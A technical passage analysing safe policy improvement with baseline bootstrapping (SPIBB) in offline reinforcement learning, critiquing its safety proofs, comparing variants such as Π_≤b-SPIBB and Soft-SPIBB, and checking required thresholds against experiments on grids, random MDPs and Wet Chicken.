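Scholl and colleagues raise a related objection to the theory of Soft-SPIBB, the variant that permits small changes on rarely observed pairs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* bounds the error in the baseline's action values with Hoeffding's inequality, as if the value computed in M̂ were an average of N_D(x,a) independent returns. The value is not such an average, because it also depends on the estimated transitions at every state the baseline may reach afterwards, each with its own count. Scholl and colleagues write that they do not know how the inequality could apply to such a value.

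They do not extend the objection to Π_b-SPIBB, which they still describe as provably safe. But Proposition 1 has the same kind of problem, because in both cases the inequality applies to an average of recorded outcomes, while the proof needs it to apply to a quantity computed from M̂. The other theorem in the Soft-SPIBB paper cannot fix this, even though the paper presents Π_b-SPIBB as a special case in which bootstrapped pairs have infinite error. That theorem assumes that the expected error at the next step is at most a fixed multiple of the current error, which is false whenever a well-observed action can lead to a state where the baseline takes a bootstrapped action.

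The solution that Scholl and colleagues propose is to average the returns that followed each use of an action in the records. This is the Monte Carlo estimate, written Q̂_D(x,a) here, and it is the estimate that the value-based algorithm of the 2017 preprint used. If the returns for each pair are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within e_Q(x,a)·G_max of the baseline's true action value, where

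e_Q(x,a) = √( (2 / N_D(x,a)) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜| / δ) ).

G_max is a bound on the absolute value of every single return. (Laroche and colleagues define V_max in the same way, but the Soft-SPIBB paper uses V_max for a bound on expected returns, which individual returns can exceed.)

Their Theorem 3 covers policies that meet two conditions in every state x. The first limits how far the new policy π moves away from the baseline, with more weight on uncertain actions:

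Σ over a of e_Q(x,a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε.

The second requires the change to look no worse than the baseline on the recorded returns:

Σ over a of Q̂_D(x,a) · π(a|x) ≥ Σ over a of Q̂_D(x,a) · π_b(a|x).

A policy that satisfies the second condition is called "advantageous". With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of a policy that satisfies both conditions is at most εG_max/(1−γ) below the baseline's from every starting state.

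The proof starts from an exact identity. The difference in value between π and π_b is the sum, over all the states that π visits, of the discounted number of visits times

Σ over a of Q(x,a) · [π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)],

where Q is the baseline's true action value. Replacing Q with Q̂_D leaves a sum that cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The replacement causes an error of at most εG_max in each state, by the first condition. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the bound.

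Scholl and colleagues use the theorem for a modified version of Soft-SPIBB, but it also has a consequence for policies in Π_b. Such a policy agrees with the baseline on every bootstrapped pair, so those pairs contribute nothing to the first condition, however uncertain they are. On the other pairs, e_Q is at most its value at N∧, and the absolute changes in probability add up to at most 2. The first condition therefore holds with ε equal to twice that value. If the policy is also advantageous, its shortfall is at most

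(2G_max / (1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜| / δ) ).

The factor 2^|𝒳| is gone, and the 4 in Theorem 2 becomes 2. For the same tolerance, and without counting any improvement in M̂, the required threshold is about 12 times lower on the 25-state grid and about 150 times lower for the ICU-Sepsis model.

This route also avoids the difficulties with Proposition 1. The new policy gives unobserved actions the same probabilities as the baseline does, so their values cancel. The baseline's action values do not depend on 𝔅, so it does not matter that the same data determine 𝔅.

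The returns must be independent, but if a patient passes through the same state twice and gets the same drug both times, both returns include everything that happens after the second visit. Using only the first visit to each pair in a trajectory makes the returns for that pair independent, provided that the trajectories are independent. It also removes the problem with random counts, since whether a trajectory reaches a pair is determined before the return from that pair begins. But N_D(x,a) then counts trajectories instead of visits, which can be a much smaller number, and each record must continue to the end of the episode. As before, the baseline must have collected the data.

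The policy that Π_b-SPIBB returns need not be advantageous. Suppose a hospital can treat an injury with medicine, which cures 50% of patients, or with surgery, which cures 90% if physiotherapy follows and 20% if it doesn't. The doctors currently order physiotherapy after one operation in ten, so surgery cures 27%. If all these choices are well observed, Π_b-SPIBB prescribes surgery with physiotherapy to everyone and reaches 90%. The second condition rules this policy out, because it compares surgery's current 27% with medicine's 50%. It would allow the hospital to order physiotherapy after every operation and, once new records reflected that change, to move patients to surgery.

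A single improvement step always meets the condition. In each state, the algorithm gives the free probability to the well-observed action with the highest average return, and it does not evaluate the new policy or improve it again. The Soft-SPIBB paper tested one-step versions of its own algorithms on random MDPs, though it computed their values in M̂. They were no safer in practice than the full versions, and they performed worse when the dataset was large. The condition may hurt performance less if the algorithm can keep iterating within it. Scholl and colleagues' modified algorithm does this, and it performed almost as well as the version without the condition.

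### Probability over environments or over datasets

Laroche and colleagues start from the percentile criterion, in which the probability 1 − δ is over environments, given the dataset. But their proof uses concentration inequalities, in which the probability is over datasets, given the environment. Statisticians call the first reading Bayesian and the second frequentist. Later papers state the guarantee in the frequentist form. Simão and colleagues write the safety criterion for the one true MDP, and Scholl and colleagues mark the probability in their theorem with a subscript 𝒟 to emphasise that the dataset is random.

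The probability that the algorithm recommends a harmful change can be very different from the probability that a recommended change is harmful. Imagine that 1,000 hospitals each run a safe policy improvement algorithm with δ = 0.05. In 980 of them, any change to current practice would cause a loss larger than ζ. In the other 20, a better treatment exists. Suppose the algorithm wrongly changes the policy in 5% of the 980 hospitals, which is 49, and finds the better treatment in all 20. The frequentist guarantee still holds in every hospital, but of the 69 hospitals that receive a new policy, 49 (71%) are worse off. A manager who knows that the algorithm has recommended a change, and that good changes are rare, should not be 95% confident that the change is safe.

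The frequentist guarantee limits the Bayesian risk on average. Whatever the true mix of environments, the overall failure rate is at most δ, and in the example it is 49 in 1,000. Failures can be concentrated in certain datasets, but with δ = 0.05, at most 10% of datasets can be ones where the new policy is more likely than not to fall short, because otherwise the overall rate would exceed 5%. To find out whether a particular dataset is one of them, the user would need a prior over environments, which the guarantee does not require because its proof uses concentration inequalities.

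## Π_≤b-SPIBB: the relaxed variant and why the theorem does not cover it

Π_b-SPIBB copies the baseline on every rarely observed action, even one whose few results were all bad. Laroche and colleagues argue in their 2017 preprint that this can do harm when the baseline is already close to optimal. A good baseline seldom takes bad actions, so rarely observed actions are likely to be bad. The baseline may also take some of them only to explore, and a policy that copies them keeps exploring.

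Π_0-SPIBB avoids this problem by dropping every bootstrapped action, including the good ones. Π_≤b-SPIBB lies between the two. It searches the set Π_≤b of all policies with

π(a|x) ≤ π_b(a|x) for every (x,a) ∈ 𝔅.

The new policy can take a bootstrapped action at most as often as the baseline does, and may drop the action entirely. Scholl and colleagues call this a "heuristic relaxation" of Π_b-SPIBB.

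At the clinic, with 100 patients and a threshold of 10, Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline whatever happened to the two patients on the alternative drug. Π_≤b-SPIBB also keeps prescribing the drug 2% of the time if both recovered at once. But if at least one of them went to hospital, the drug's estimated action value is at most about 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the standard drug, and Π_≤b-SPIBB stops prescribing it. This happens in 84% of datasets with two trials, because the drug's true cure rate is 40%. When it does, true performance rises from 0.832 to 0.835, the best possible. Π_b-SPIBB cannot make the same change until the drug has ten trials, which takes about 500 patients.

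### The greedy step

Π_≤b-SPIBB uses the same policy iteration as Π_b-SPIBB, with a different improvement step. In each state, the algorithm

1. sorts the actions by their estimated value Q, highest first;
2. goes down the list and gives each bootstrapped action its full baseline probability;
3. gives all the remaining probability to the first well-observed action it reaches, and stops.

Actions further down the list get probability 0. This maximizes the average Q under the constraint, because actions with higher Q receive as much probability as they are allowed first. The constraint limits the probability of each bootstrapped action, but a well-observed action can take all that is left.

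The table completes the earlier example of a state with four actions. It includes Π_0-SPIBB for comparison.

| Action | Estimated Q | Baseline | In 𝔅 | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB | Π_0-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Estimated value of the state | | 2.6 | | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

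Π_≤b-SPIBB starts with a₄ and gives it its baseline share of 0.2, because it is bootstrapped. The remaining 0.8 goes to the next action, a₃, which is well observed. The estimated value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2. The gain over Π_b-SPIBB comes from moving a share of 0.1 from a₁, worth 1, to a₃, worth 3. Π_0-SPIBB makes the same move but also gives a₄ no share, and in this example the resulting loss exactly offsets the gain.

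The constraint protects against overestimates but not underestimates. If the true value of a₄ is 0 and the other estimates are correct, the baseline is worth 1.8, Π_b-SPIBB's policy 2.2 and Π_≤b-SPIBB's policy 2.4. Suppose instead that a₁ had a few unlucky trials and its true value is 9. The baseline is then worth 3.4 and Π_b-SPIBB's policy 3.8, but Π_≤b-SPIBB's policy is worth only 3.2 because it has dropped a₁, the best action in the state.

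If every action in a state is bootstrapped, Π_≤b-SPIBB copies the baseline there exactly, even when some actions have low estimated values. The baseline's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one would mean raising another, which the constraint forbids. Π_≤b-SPIBB can depart from the baseline in a state with only one well-observed action, whereas Π_b-SPIBB needs two.

### What remains of the proof

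Policy iteration still converges in the estimated model. In each state that has a well-observed action, the algorithm chooses which bootstrapped actions to keep and which well-observed action gets the remaining probability. The state with four actions allows eight such combinations, compared with two for Π_b-SPIBB. As before, these combinations can serve as the actions of an ordinary finite MDP, so policy iteration finds the best allowed policy.

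The baseline still satisfies the constraint, so the new policy performs at least as well as the baseline in M̂. It also performs at least as well in M̂ as the policy of Π_b-SPIBB, because Π_≤b contains every policy in Π_b. The proof of the formula in Theorem 2 does not apply to the new policy, so the smaller ζ that the formula would give for a larger improvement is not a proven guarantee.

The options in the proof take bootstrapped actions with the same probabilities as the baseline. A policy that drops one of these actions changes what happens inside the options, so the recorded runs are no longer samples of that policy's behaviour.

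In the chain of three states, when the baseline takes the rare action in state 2 only 1% of the time, all four recorded uses led to state 3, although the true probability is one half. If state 3 is bad, the rare action looks worse than it is, and Π_≤b-SPIBB may drop it, a decision that Π_b-SPIBB never has to make. The option for "forward" mixes the outcomes of the rare and standard actions and has an L1 error of only about 0.008, but the decision to drop the rare action depends on that action's own estimate, which has an L1 error of 1.

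Later theoretical work has mostly kept the stricter constraint. Engelen et al. and Galesloot et al. both define SPIBB as copying the baseline's probabilities exactly on uncertain pairs.

### Three unlucky trials

The danger is greatest when the data do not come from the baseline. Suppose a hospital has recently changed its practice. Its doctors used to give nearly everyone treatment h, and they now give treatment g to 90% of patients and h to 10%. The records are still almost all from the old practice, with 10,000 uses of h and three of g. Each case ends after one treatment. Treatment g earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while h earns 0.3 on average. The current practice is the baseline, and its performance is

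0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57.

All three trials of g fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The estimated value of g is then 0, so Π_≤b-SPIBB ranks h first. Since h is well observed, it gets all the probability, and performance falls from 0.57 to 0.30. Π_b-SPIBB keeps g at 90%, because g's count is too low to justify a change in either direction.

A larger threshold does not help. In these datasets, Π_≤b-SPIBB returns the same policy for every threshold up to 10,000, because h remains well observed. A threshold above 10,000 would put h into 𝔅 too, and the algorithm would then return the baseline.

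The formula of Theorem 2 gives the wrong answer here. The model has two states, before and after treatment, and two actions. With V_max = 1, δ = 0.05, N∧ = 10,000 and γ = 0 (since nothing follows the treatment), the allowance for error is 0.14. In M̂ the baseline's performance is about 0.03 and the new policy's is about 0.30, an improvement of 0.27. The formula gives ζ = 0.14 − 0.27 = −0.13, which would guarantee a gain of at least 0.13. The new policy actually performs 0.27 worse than the baseline. This happens in 6.4% of datasets, although δ allows failures in only 5%.

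The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data, so the example does not contradict it. But the example shows that Π_≤b-SPIBB depends on this assumption even in a problem with a single decision, where Π_b-SPIBB does not. The failure rate can also be much higher. If h earned 0.35 on average instead of 0.3, the algorithm would drop g even after one success in three trials, and so would drop it in about 35% of datasets. When Laroche and colleagues collected data on their grid with a uniformly random policy instead of the baseline, Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better than Π_≤b-SPIBB, the reverse of the usual order.

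### Why data from the baseline reduce the risk

If the hospital's records came from its current practice, they would contain far more uses of g than of h. If 10% of patients receive h, records with 100 uses of h would cover about 1,000 patients, about 900 of whom received g. In general, if a state appears n times in the data and the baseline takes an action there with probability p, the action occurs about pn times in that state.

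This relation suggests a rough estimate of what a mistaken drop can cost. Let L be the logarithm in the error function, log(2|𝒳||𝒜|2^|𝒳| / δ). With pn observations, the error in the action's estimated value is roughly √(2L/(pn)), in units of V_max. Dropping the action moves only a share p of the probability, so the cost is roughly

p · √(2L/(pn)) = √(2Lp/n).

The algorithm can drop the action only if some other action in the same state has at least N∧ observations. Therefore n is at least N∧, and since p is at most 1, the cost is at most

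√(2L/N∧),

which is the ε of Theorem 2. If an action becomes four times rarer, the error in its estimate doubles, but the policy has only a quarter as much probability at stake, so the possible cost halves.

For example, if the clinic has records of 1,000 patients, about 20 took the alternative drug. With δ = 0.05, the error bound for 20 observations is 0.87, too large to conclude much about the drug. But the drug's probability is only 2%, so the estimated loss from wrongly dropping it is 0.02 × 0.87 ≈ 0.017. For comparison, ε is 0.39 at a threshold of 100. In the hospital example, g has a probability of 0.9 but only three observations, and the same calculation gives 1.9, more than any possible loss.

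This estimate is an unproven heuristic that does not come from the SPIBB papers. It covers one action in one state, and dropping several actions can cause a larger loss. If the same total probability is spread over k equally rare actions, each has fewer observations, and the estimated loss grows by a factor of √k. In the ICU-Sepsis model, which has 25 actions, this factor could be almost 5. The heuristic also ignores random variation in the counts and how a wrong decision in one state affects choices elsewhere.

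A full proof might use different options. If the user fixed in advance which bootstrapped actions to keep, an option could run through the kept actions and stop whenever the baseline draws any other action. With data from the baseline, each recorded use of a well-observed action would again be a sample run of its option, even though the new policy drops some actions. But the algorithm decides which actions to keep after seeing the data, so the proof would have to cover every possible set of kept actions. A union bound over all these sets would weaken the guarantee as much as the one over every possible 𝔅. The proof would also need to connect the counted options to the ones computed from M̂, a step that is missing for Π_b-SPIBB too.

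### Methods that limit the cost of dropping actions

The constraint in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* weights each change in an action's probability, whether an increase or a decrease, by that action's error bound. If the new policy never takes an action that has pn observations, the weighted change for that action is p · √(2L/(pn)), the same quantity as in the heuristic.

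The theorem of Scholl and colleagues turns this kind of limit into a guarantee for "advantageous" policies, which may drop rare actions. With the theorem's smaller logarithm, the error bounds at the clinic with 1,000 patients are 0.74 for the alternative drug and 0.11 for the standard drug. Moving a share of 0.02 from one drug to the other gives a total of 0.02 × (0.74 + 0.11), or about 0.017. With γ = 0.9 and returns of at most 1, the theorem then limits the loss to 0.17. This bound is valid but loose, because moving 2% of patients can change the expected return by at most 0.02. In the hospital example the corresponding bound is about 1.7, which rightly rules out no possible loss.

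Scholl and colleagues also propose a variant that follows the idea of Π_≤b-SPIBB, called Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Its constraint counts only increases in probability:

Σ over a of e(x,a) · max{0, π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)} ≤ ε.

Setting the error to infinity on 𝔅 and to ε everywhere else gives exactly the set Π_≤b, because the increases in a state cannot add up to more than 1. Like Π_≤b-SPIBB, the variant has no safety theorem. A policy can lower the probability of an uncertain action without using any of its allowance, so the constraint does not account for the risk in the hospital example.

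*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule for dropping rare actions. Its algorithm, Decision Points RL, looks for actions with at least N∧ observations whose estimated value under the baseline is no lower than the baseline's estimated average value in that state. If a state has any such actions, the new policy always takes one of them and drops the rest. Otherwise, the algorithm defers to the baseline, for example by leaving the decision to the doctor. It therefore does not need the baseline's probabilities, which Π_≤b-SPIBB uses as limits.

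The baseline's average value in a state comes from all n visits, and rare actions contribute to it in proportion to how often the baseline takes them, so the comparison needs no separate estimate for any rare action. Both sides of the comparison therefore rest on at least N∧ observations. Sharma and colleagues state safety bounds that depend on N∧ but not on the number of states or actions.

With only two actions, the standard drug's average is at least the overall average exactly when it is at least the alternative's. At the clinic, Decision Points RL therefore drops the alternative drug in the same datasets as Π_≤b-SPIBB does. The decision is equivalent to comparing the average for 98 patients with the average for all 100, although it seems to depend on two patients. This equivalence requires data from the baseline. In the hospital's old records, the overall average is almost entirely the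 average for h and contains little information about the current practice.

With more actions, the two methods can differ. If the estimates in the table above are the baseline's action values, their average is 2.6, and a₃ is the only well-observed action that reaches it. Decision Points RL gives a₃ all the probability, while Π_≤b-SPIBB also keeps a₄ at 0.2 because its estimate is high, though based on few samples.

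### When the new policy collects the next dataset

However, Laroche and colleagues suggest that Π_b-SPIBB may be better in what they call the growing batch setting, where each new policy collects more data for the next round of learning. Their reason is that Π_b-SPIBB keeps trying actions that the data do not yet cover well.

Suppose the clinic's alternative drug actually cures 90% of patients, while the standard drug cures 70%. Their action values are 0.945 and 0.835. There is a 19% chance that at least one of the two patients who tried the alternative did not recover at once, in which case Π_≤b-SPIBB drops it. The immediate loss is only 0.02 × 0.11, or about 0.002.

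In the next round, however, the policy without the drug is the new baseline, so the drug's baseline probability is 0. No more patients take the drug, so its count stays at two and it remains in 𝔅. Π_≤b-SPIBB therefore cannot raise the drug's probability, however many patients the clinic treats. Π_b-SPIBB would have kept the drug at 2%. Another 10,000 patients would provide about 200 more trials, enough to show that the drug is better, and the clinic could then give it to everyone and raise performance from 0.837 to 0.945.

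## 2019 to 2026: thresholds used in tests and thresholds the theorem requires

Laroche and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulated environments, where they could compute the true performance of every policy. Their main test used a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a performance of 0.6 and the baseline 0.4.

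They generated datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each dataset with every algorithm, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported the average performance and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs, here 1,000 runs.

When the 1%-CVaR, the mean of the worst 1% of runs, is above the baseline, fewer than 1% of the runs fell below the baseline. If 1% or more had, the worst 1% would all be below it, and so would their mean. In that case, the algorithm met the safe-improvement criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01 for that environment and dataset size, apart from the small sampling error of 100,000 runs.

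Π_≤b-SPIBB reached this standard at every dataset size. Π_b-SPIBB did slightly worse, but it fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and a dataset of ten trajectories. With N∧ = 20, both variants were safe throughout and came close to the optimum on large datasets. The plotted thresholds run from 5 to 100.

The strongest competitor was Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), a method based on the work of Petrik and colleagues. It subtracts κ/√N_D(x,a) from the estimated reward of each state-action pair, which penalizes rarely tried actions more. On average it did as well as Π_≤b-SPIBB, but on small datasets some of its runs were catastrophic. It was also hard to tune. Only κ = 0.003 worked well. With κ = 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL, and with κ = 0.004 the agent was too cautious to approach the goal.

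According to Laroche and colleagues, the theory behind the penalty requires a κ of about 100, but their formula gives 141. Dropping the 2 under the square root gives 100. The κ that worked was more than 30,000 times smaller than the one with a guarantee.

In another test on the same grid, a uniformly random policy collected the data, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Random data contain many trials of every action, which helped Basic RL become safe at 100 trajectories. Both SPIBB variants still clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories. Π_≤b-SPIBB lost its usual lead over Π_b-SPIBB because a low count in random data doesn't suggest that an action is bad.

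### Random environments and a helicopter

Laroche and colleagues also generated a new MDP at random for each of 100,000 repetitions, because results from one grid might depend on its layout. Every state has four actions, each of which can lead to four states, and the only reward is 1 for reaching a terminal state that is hard to get to from the start. The main text gives 50 states, but the appendix gives 25 for the reported experiments.

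They set the quality of the baseline with a parameter η between 0.1 and 0.9, so that

ρ(π_b, M) = η · (optimal performance) + (1 − η) · (performance of the uniformly random policy).

To build such a baseline, they started from the optimal action values, made the choice of action partly random, and then moved probability away from the best actions until performance dropped to the target.

With η = 0.1, the baseline is little better than random choice, so almost any change improves it. Basic RL and RaMDP did best here, both on average and in the worst runs. The SPIBB algorithms stayed too close to the poor baseline when datasets were small, but caught up on larger ones.

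With η = 0.9, a new policy can improve only a little on the baseline but can do much worse. Π_≤b-SPIBB had the highest average, followed by RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB and Basic RL, but in the worst 1% of runs only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by the paper's standard. Π_≤b-SPIBB with N∧ = 10 stayed safe across all baselines and dataset sizes, whereas RaMDP was unsafe for good baselines and for small datasets. Π_≤b-SPIBB became slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 when the threshold was very low.

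The environment changes with every run here, so the worst 1% of runs can come from unlucky datasets or from unusually difficult environments. The result is a probability over both datasets and environments, with the random generator acting as a prior over environments. An algorithm can score well and still fail often in a few of them.

In their last experiment of 2019, Laroche and colleagues went beyond finite MDPs and tested SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version, on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's state is its position and velocity, and it has to land close to a target by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. To compute the pseudo-count for an action in the current state, they gave each recorded use of that action a weight of 1 minus the distance between the state where it was used and the current state, or 0 if that distance exceeded 1, and added up the weights.

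The SPIBB-DQN experiments trained 300 networks for each setting, on datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average from N∧ = 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of runs from N∧ = 8 upwards. Ordinary DQN produced very different policies from a single dataset, depending on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable from N∧ = 4. The safety theorem does not cover this task, which has infinitely many states.

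### The test thresholds in the bound

Theorem 2 applies to the finite environments when the baseline collects the data. The table gives the theorem's allowance for error with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.1. The 25-state random MDPs have the same values as the grid because they also have four actions.

| Threshold N∧ | Allowance, 25-state grid | Allowance, 50-state random MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 253 | 332 |
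| 10 | 179 | 234 |
| 20 | 126 | 166 |
| 100 | 56 | 74 |
| 1 million | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 32 million | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Returns in these environments lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose as much as the allowance of 126. The theorem subtracts the improvement in the estimated model M̂ from the allowance, but that improvement is at most 1. On the grid, the baseline's performance is 0.4, so even the worst possible policy loses only 0.4. The allowance falls to 0.4 at about 2 million observations per state-action pair. For ζ = 0.1, ignoring any improvement in M̂, the required threshold is about 32 million.

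None of the test datasets came close to these numbers. A return of 0.4 corresponds to a trajectory of about 18 steps, so 10,000 trajectories contain very roughly 200,000 transitions, spread over about 100 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 32 million, Π_b-SPIBB would have returned the baseline in every run. Collecting 32 million observations of every pair would take more than 3 billion transitions, even if the baseline spread them evenly.

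The theorem therefore does not explain the good empirical results at N∧ = 20, because terrible results would have been equally compatible with it. Nor does it support the remark by Laroche and colleagues that the theory predicts a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the optimum. The optimal performance in the random MDPs averages about 0.6, so at η = 0.9 that distance is at most about 0.06 and half of it is at most about 0.03, whereas the theorem allows a loss of 234.

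The figure of 32 million is a product of four numbers:

32 × 400 × 100 × 25.

The 32 is the constant in the formula, 400 is the square of the 20-step horizon, 100 is 1/ζ², and 25 is the logarithm. If Laroche and colleagues are right that a tighter version of Lemma 1 holds, the 32 becomes an 8 and the requirement falls to about 8 million. The number of states affects only the logarithm, and even if the logarithm were 1, the product with the original constant of 32 would still be 1.28 million.

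Most of the gap between the tested and required thresholds arises because the proof covers a worst case in which all the errors in M̂ add up. On the grid, errors in different cells are largely unrelated and partly cancel. A wrong move also does little harm, since an agent that steps away from the goal can step back, and the two-step delay reduces its return by only about 10%. An environment with irreversible mistakes might need a threshold much higher than 20, but it is hard to tell from the 2019 tests how high.

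### A boat above a waterfall

Scholl and colleagues tried to run an experiment in which the safety bounds would be informative. They used Wet Chicken, a task in which a boat floats on a river above a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over starts again upstream. The river has 25 positions, with a strong current on one side and strong turbulence on the other. The boat has five actions: drifting, paddling back at half or full strength, and moving left or right.

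The first comparison used parameters tuned for performance alone. The tuned threshold for both Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB was 7 on Wet Chicken and 10 on the random MDPs with η = 0.9. Over 10,000 runs, methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions mostly had higher average performance. Methods that restrict the policy, including the SPIBB family, generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, although one value-lowering method overtook them on the random MDPs when datasets were large. Within the SPIBB family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best and the two original algorithms performed worst.

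With V_max = 20, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 7, the guarantee allows a loss of about 4,300 on Wet Chicken, where no return exceeds 80. For their test of the bounds, Scholl and colleagues therefore calculated the threshold that would guarantee a loss of at most 8, which was 1,832,114 observations per pair. They judged that Π_b-SPIBB would return the baseline unless it had far more than 10 million observations, so they left it out of the experiment.

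The printed number contains a slip, though it does not affect this decision. With 25 states, five actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives

(32 × 20²) / (8² × 0.05²) × log(2 × 25 × 5 × 2²⁵ / 0.05) ≈ 2.07 million.

The value 1,832,114 results from δ = 0.95, so the calculation probably used the confidence level instead of the failure probability. The printed formula for N∧ also omits the square on V_max and, taken literally, would give only about 103,000.

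The choice of V_max affects the threshold more than either slip. Scholl and colleagues use 20 because expected returns, once centred, stay within about 20 of zero, but single returns can be 40 away. Laroche and colleagues define V_max as a bound on the return itself, and with V_max = 40 the threshold is four times as high, about 8.3 million.

A guaranteed loss of at most 8 is also a weak guarantee. The baseline scored 29.5 in this experiment, so the guaranteed performance would be only 21.5. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 20.7, and the optimum is 43.1.

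The experiment used two other algorithms. One was Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which Scholl and colleagues designed to satisfy their theorem on "advantageous" policies. They ran it with error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and with bounds from Maurer and Pontil's inequality, which are tighter when the observed returns vary little. The other was DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and favors actions with low variance. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs.

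| Steps in the dataset | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB (Hoeffding) | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB (Maurer and Pontil) | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The lower bound for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 in every row, because its user fixes the tolerated loss in advance. With a million steps, the algorithm clearly improved on the baseline even in its worst runs, whereas Π_b-SPIBB with the required threshold could not have changed the baseline policy with that much data. Halving the tolerated loss to 4 reduced the gains. At a million steps, the worst-case scores fell from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and from 35.4 to 33.2 with the other inequality. Cutting δ to 0.001 reduced the gains much less.

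DUIPI's bounds look far better, but the method assumes that the action values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between them, and propagates uncertainty with a linear approximation. All the bounds held in all 10,000 runs, although the settings allowed failures in 1% of them. Scholl and colleagues think this suggests that the bounds may be too loose.

Their theorem also covers advantageous policies in Π_b. For these policies, the same tolerance of 8, with δ = 0.05 and returns within 40 of the centre, requires about 680,000 observations per pair. That is about a twelfth of the 8.3 million that Theorem 2 requires, but the observations for just one of the 125 pairs would still fill more than half of the largest dataset in the experiment.

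### Splitting each transition into two-way steps

Wienhöft and colleagues replace the factor 2^|𝒳| with 2² by splitting each transition into steps with two possible outcomes. For example, if an action can lead to four states, the process goes either to the first state or to an added state. From that added state it goes either to the second state or to another added state, which leads to the third or fourth. The added states introduce no reward or discounting, so every policy's performance is unchanged. This construction is used only in the proof, and the algorithm runs on the original data.

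In exchange, the proof has to cover the added states, and there can be up to |𝒳|²|𝒜| states in total. The required threshold becomes

N∧ = (32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)) · log(8|𝒳|²|𝒜|² / δ).

In effect, 4|𝒳||𝒜| replaces 2^|𝒳| inside the logarithm, which is an improvement for all but the smallest environments. The clinic, with three states and two actions, is an exception because 2³ = 8 is less than 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

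The table compares the two formulas for four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the values that Wienhöft and colleagues use in their example.

| States | Theorem 2 | Two-way steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100.2 million | 20.9 million | 4.8 |
| 250 | 234 million | 23.3 million | 10 |

They describe the reduction as a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give that factor only at about 250 states. The reduction keeps growing with the size of the environment. For the ICU-Sepsis model, with 716 states, 25 actions and δ = 0.05, the threshold falls by a factor of about 21.

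They also derive a second bound, which replaces Weissman's inequality with an exact calculation for two outcomes. The calculation uses a uniform prior over the unknown probability to find an interval that contains it with the required confidence, given the data. For the settings in the table, this bound requires about 12.5 million observations per pair with 25 states and 16 million with 100. Because of the prior, its guarantee is Bayesian, while the one from Weissman's inequality is frequentist.

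Wienhöft and colleagues call more than 10 million samples per pair infeasible in practice, so they tested the bounds indirectly. They picked a small threshold for ordinary SPIBB, computed the ζ that Theorem 2 assigns to it, and reran SPIBB with the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new bounds. On the 25-state grid, for example, a threshold of 20 under the old bound corresponds to 11 under the first new one.

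The experiment used the grid, Wet Chicken and a resource-gathering task with 376 states, with 1,000 repetitions for each dataset size. The lower thresholds let the algorithm depart from the baseline sooner. On the grid, the threshold from the second bound produced improvements with about half as much data as the original threshold. But in the example with thresholds of 20 and 11, both share a ζ of about 126, so they come with the same empty guarantee. The experiment shows that a lower threshold can work well on these tasks, but a user could also have found this by lowering the threshold directly.

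The proof also wrongly applies Weissman's inequality with two outcomes, when an option can have as many outcomes as before. The proof treats the only action in each added state as bootstrapped, so an option that enters an added state continues until it reaches one of the original states. Letting options stop in the added states would not be enough to fix this, because those states have fewer observations. If an action has 100 observations and four equally likely next states, the first two-way step has all 100, the second about 75 and the third about 50. Some of these counts can be below N∧ even when the action's own count is above it.

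### Pooling the counts of similar actions

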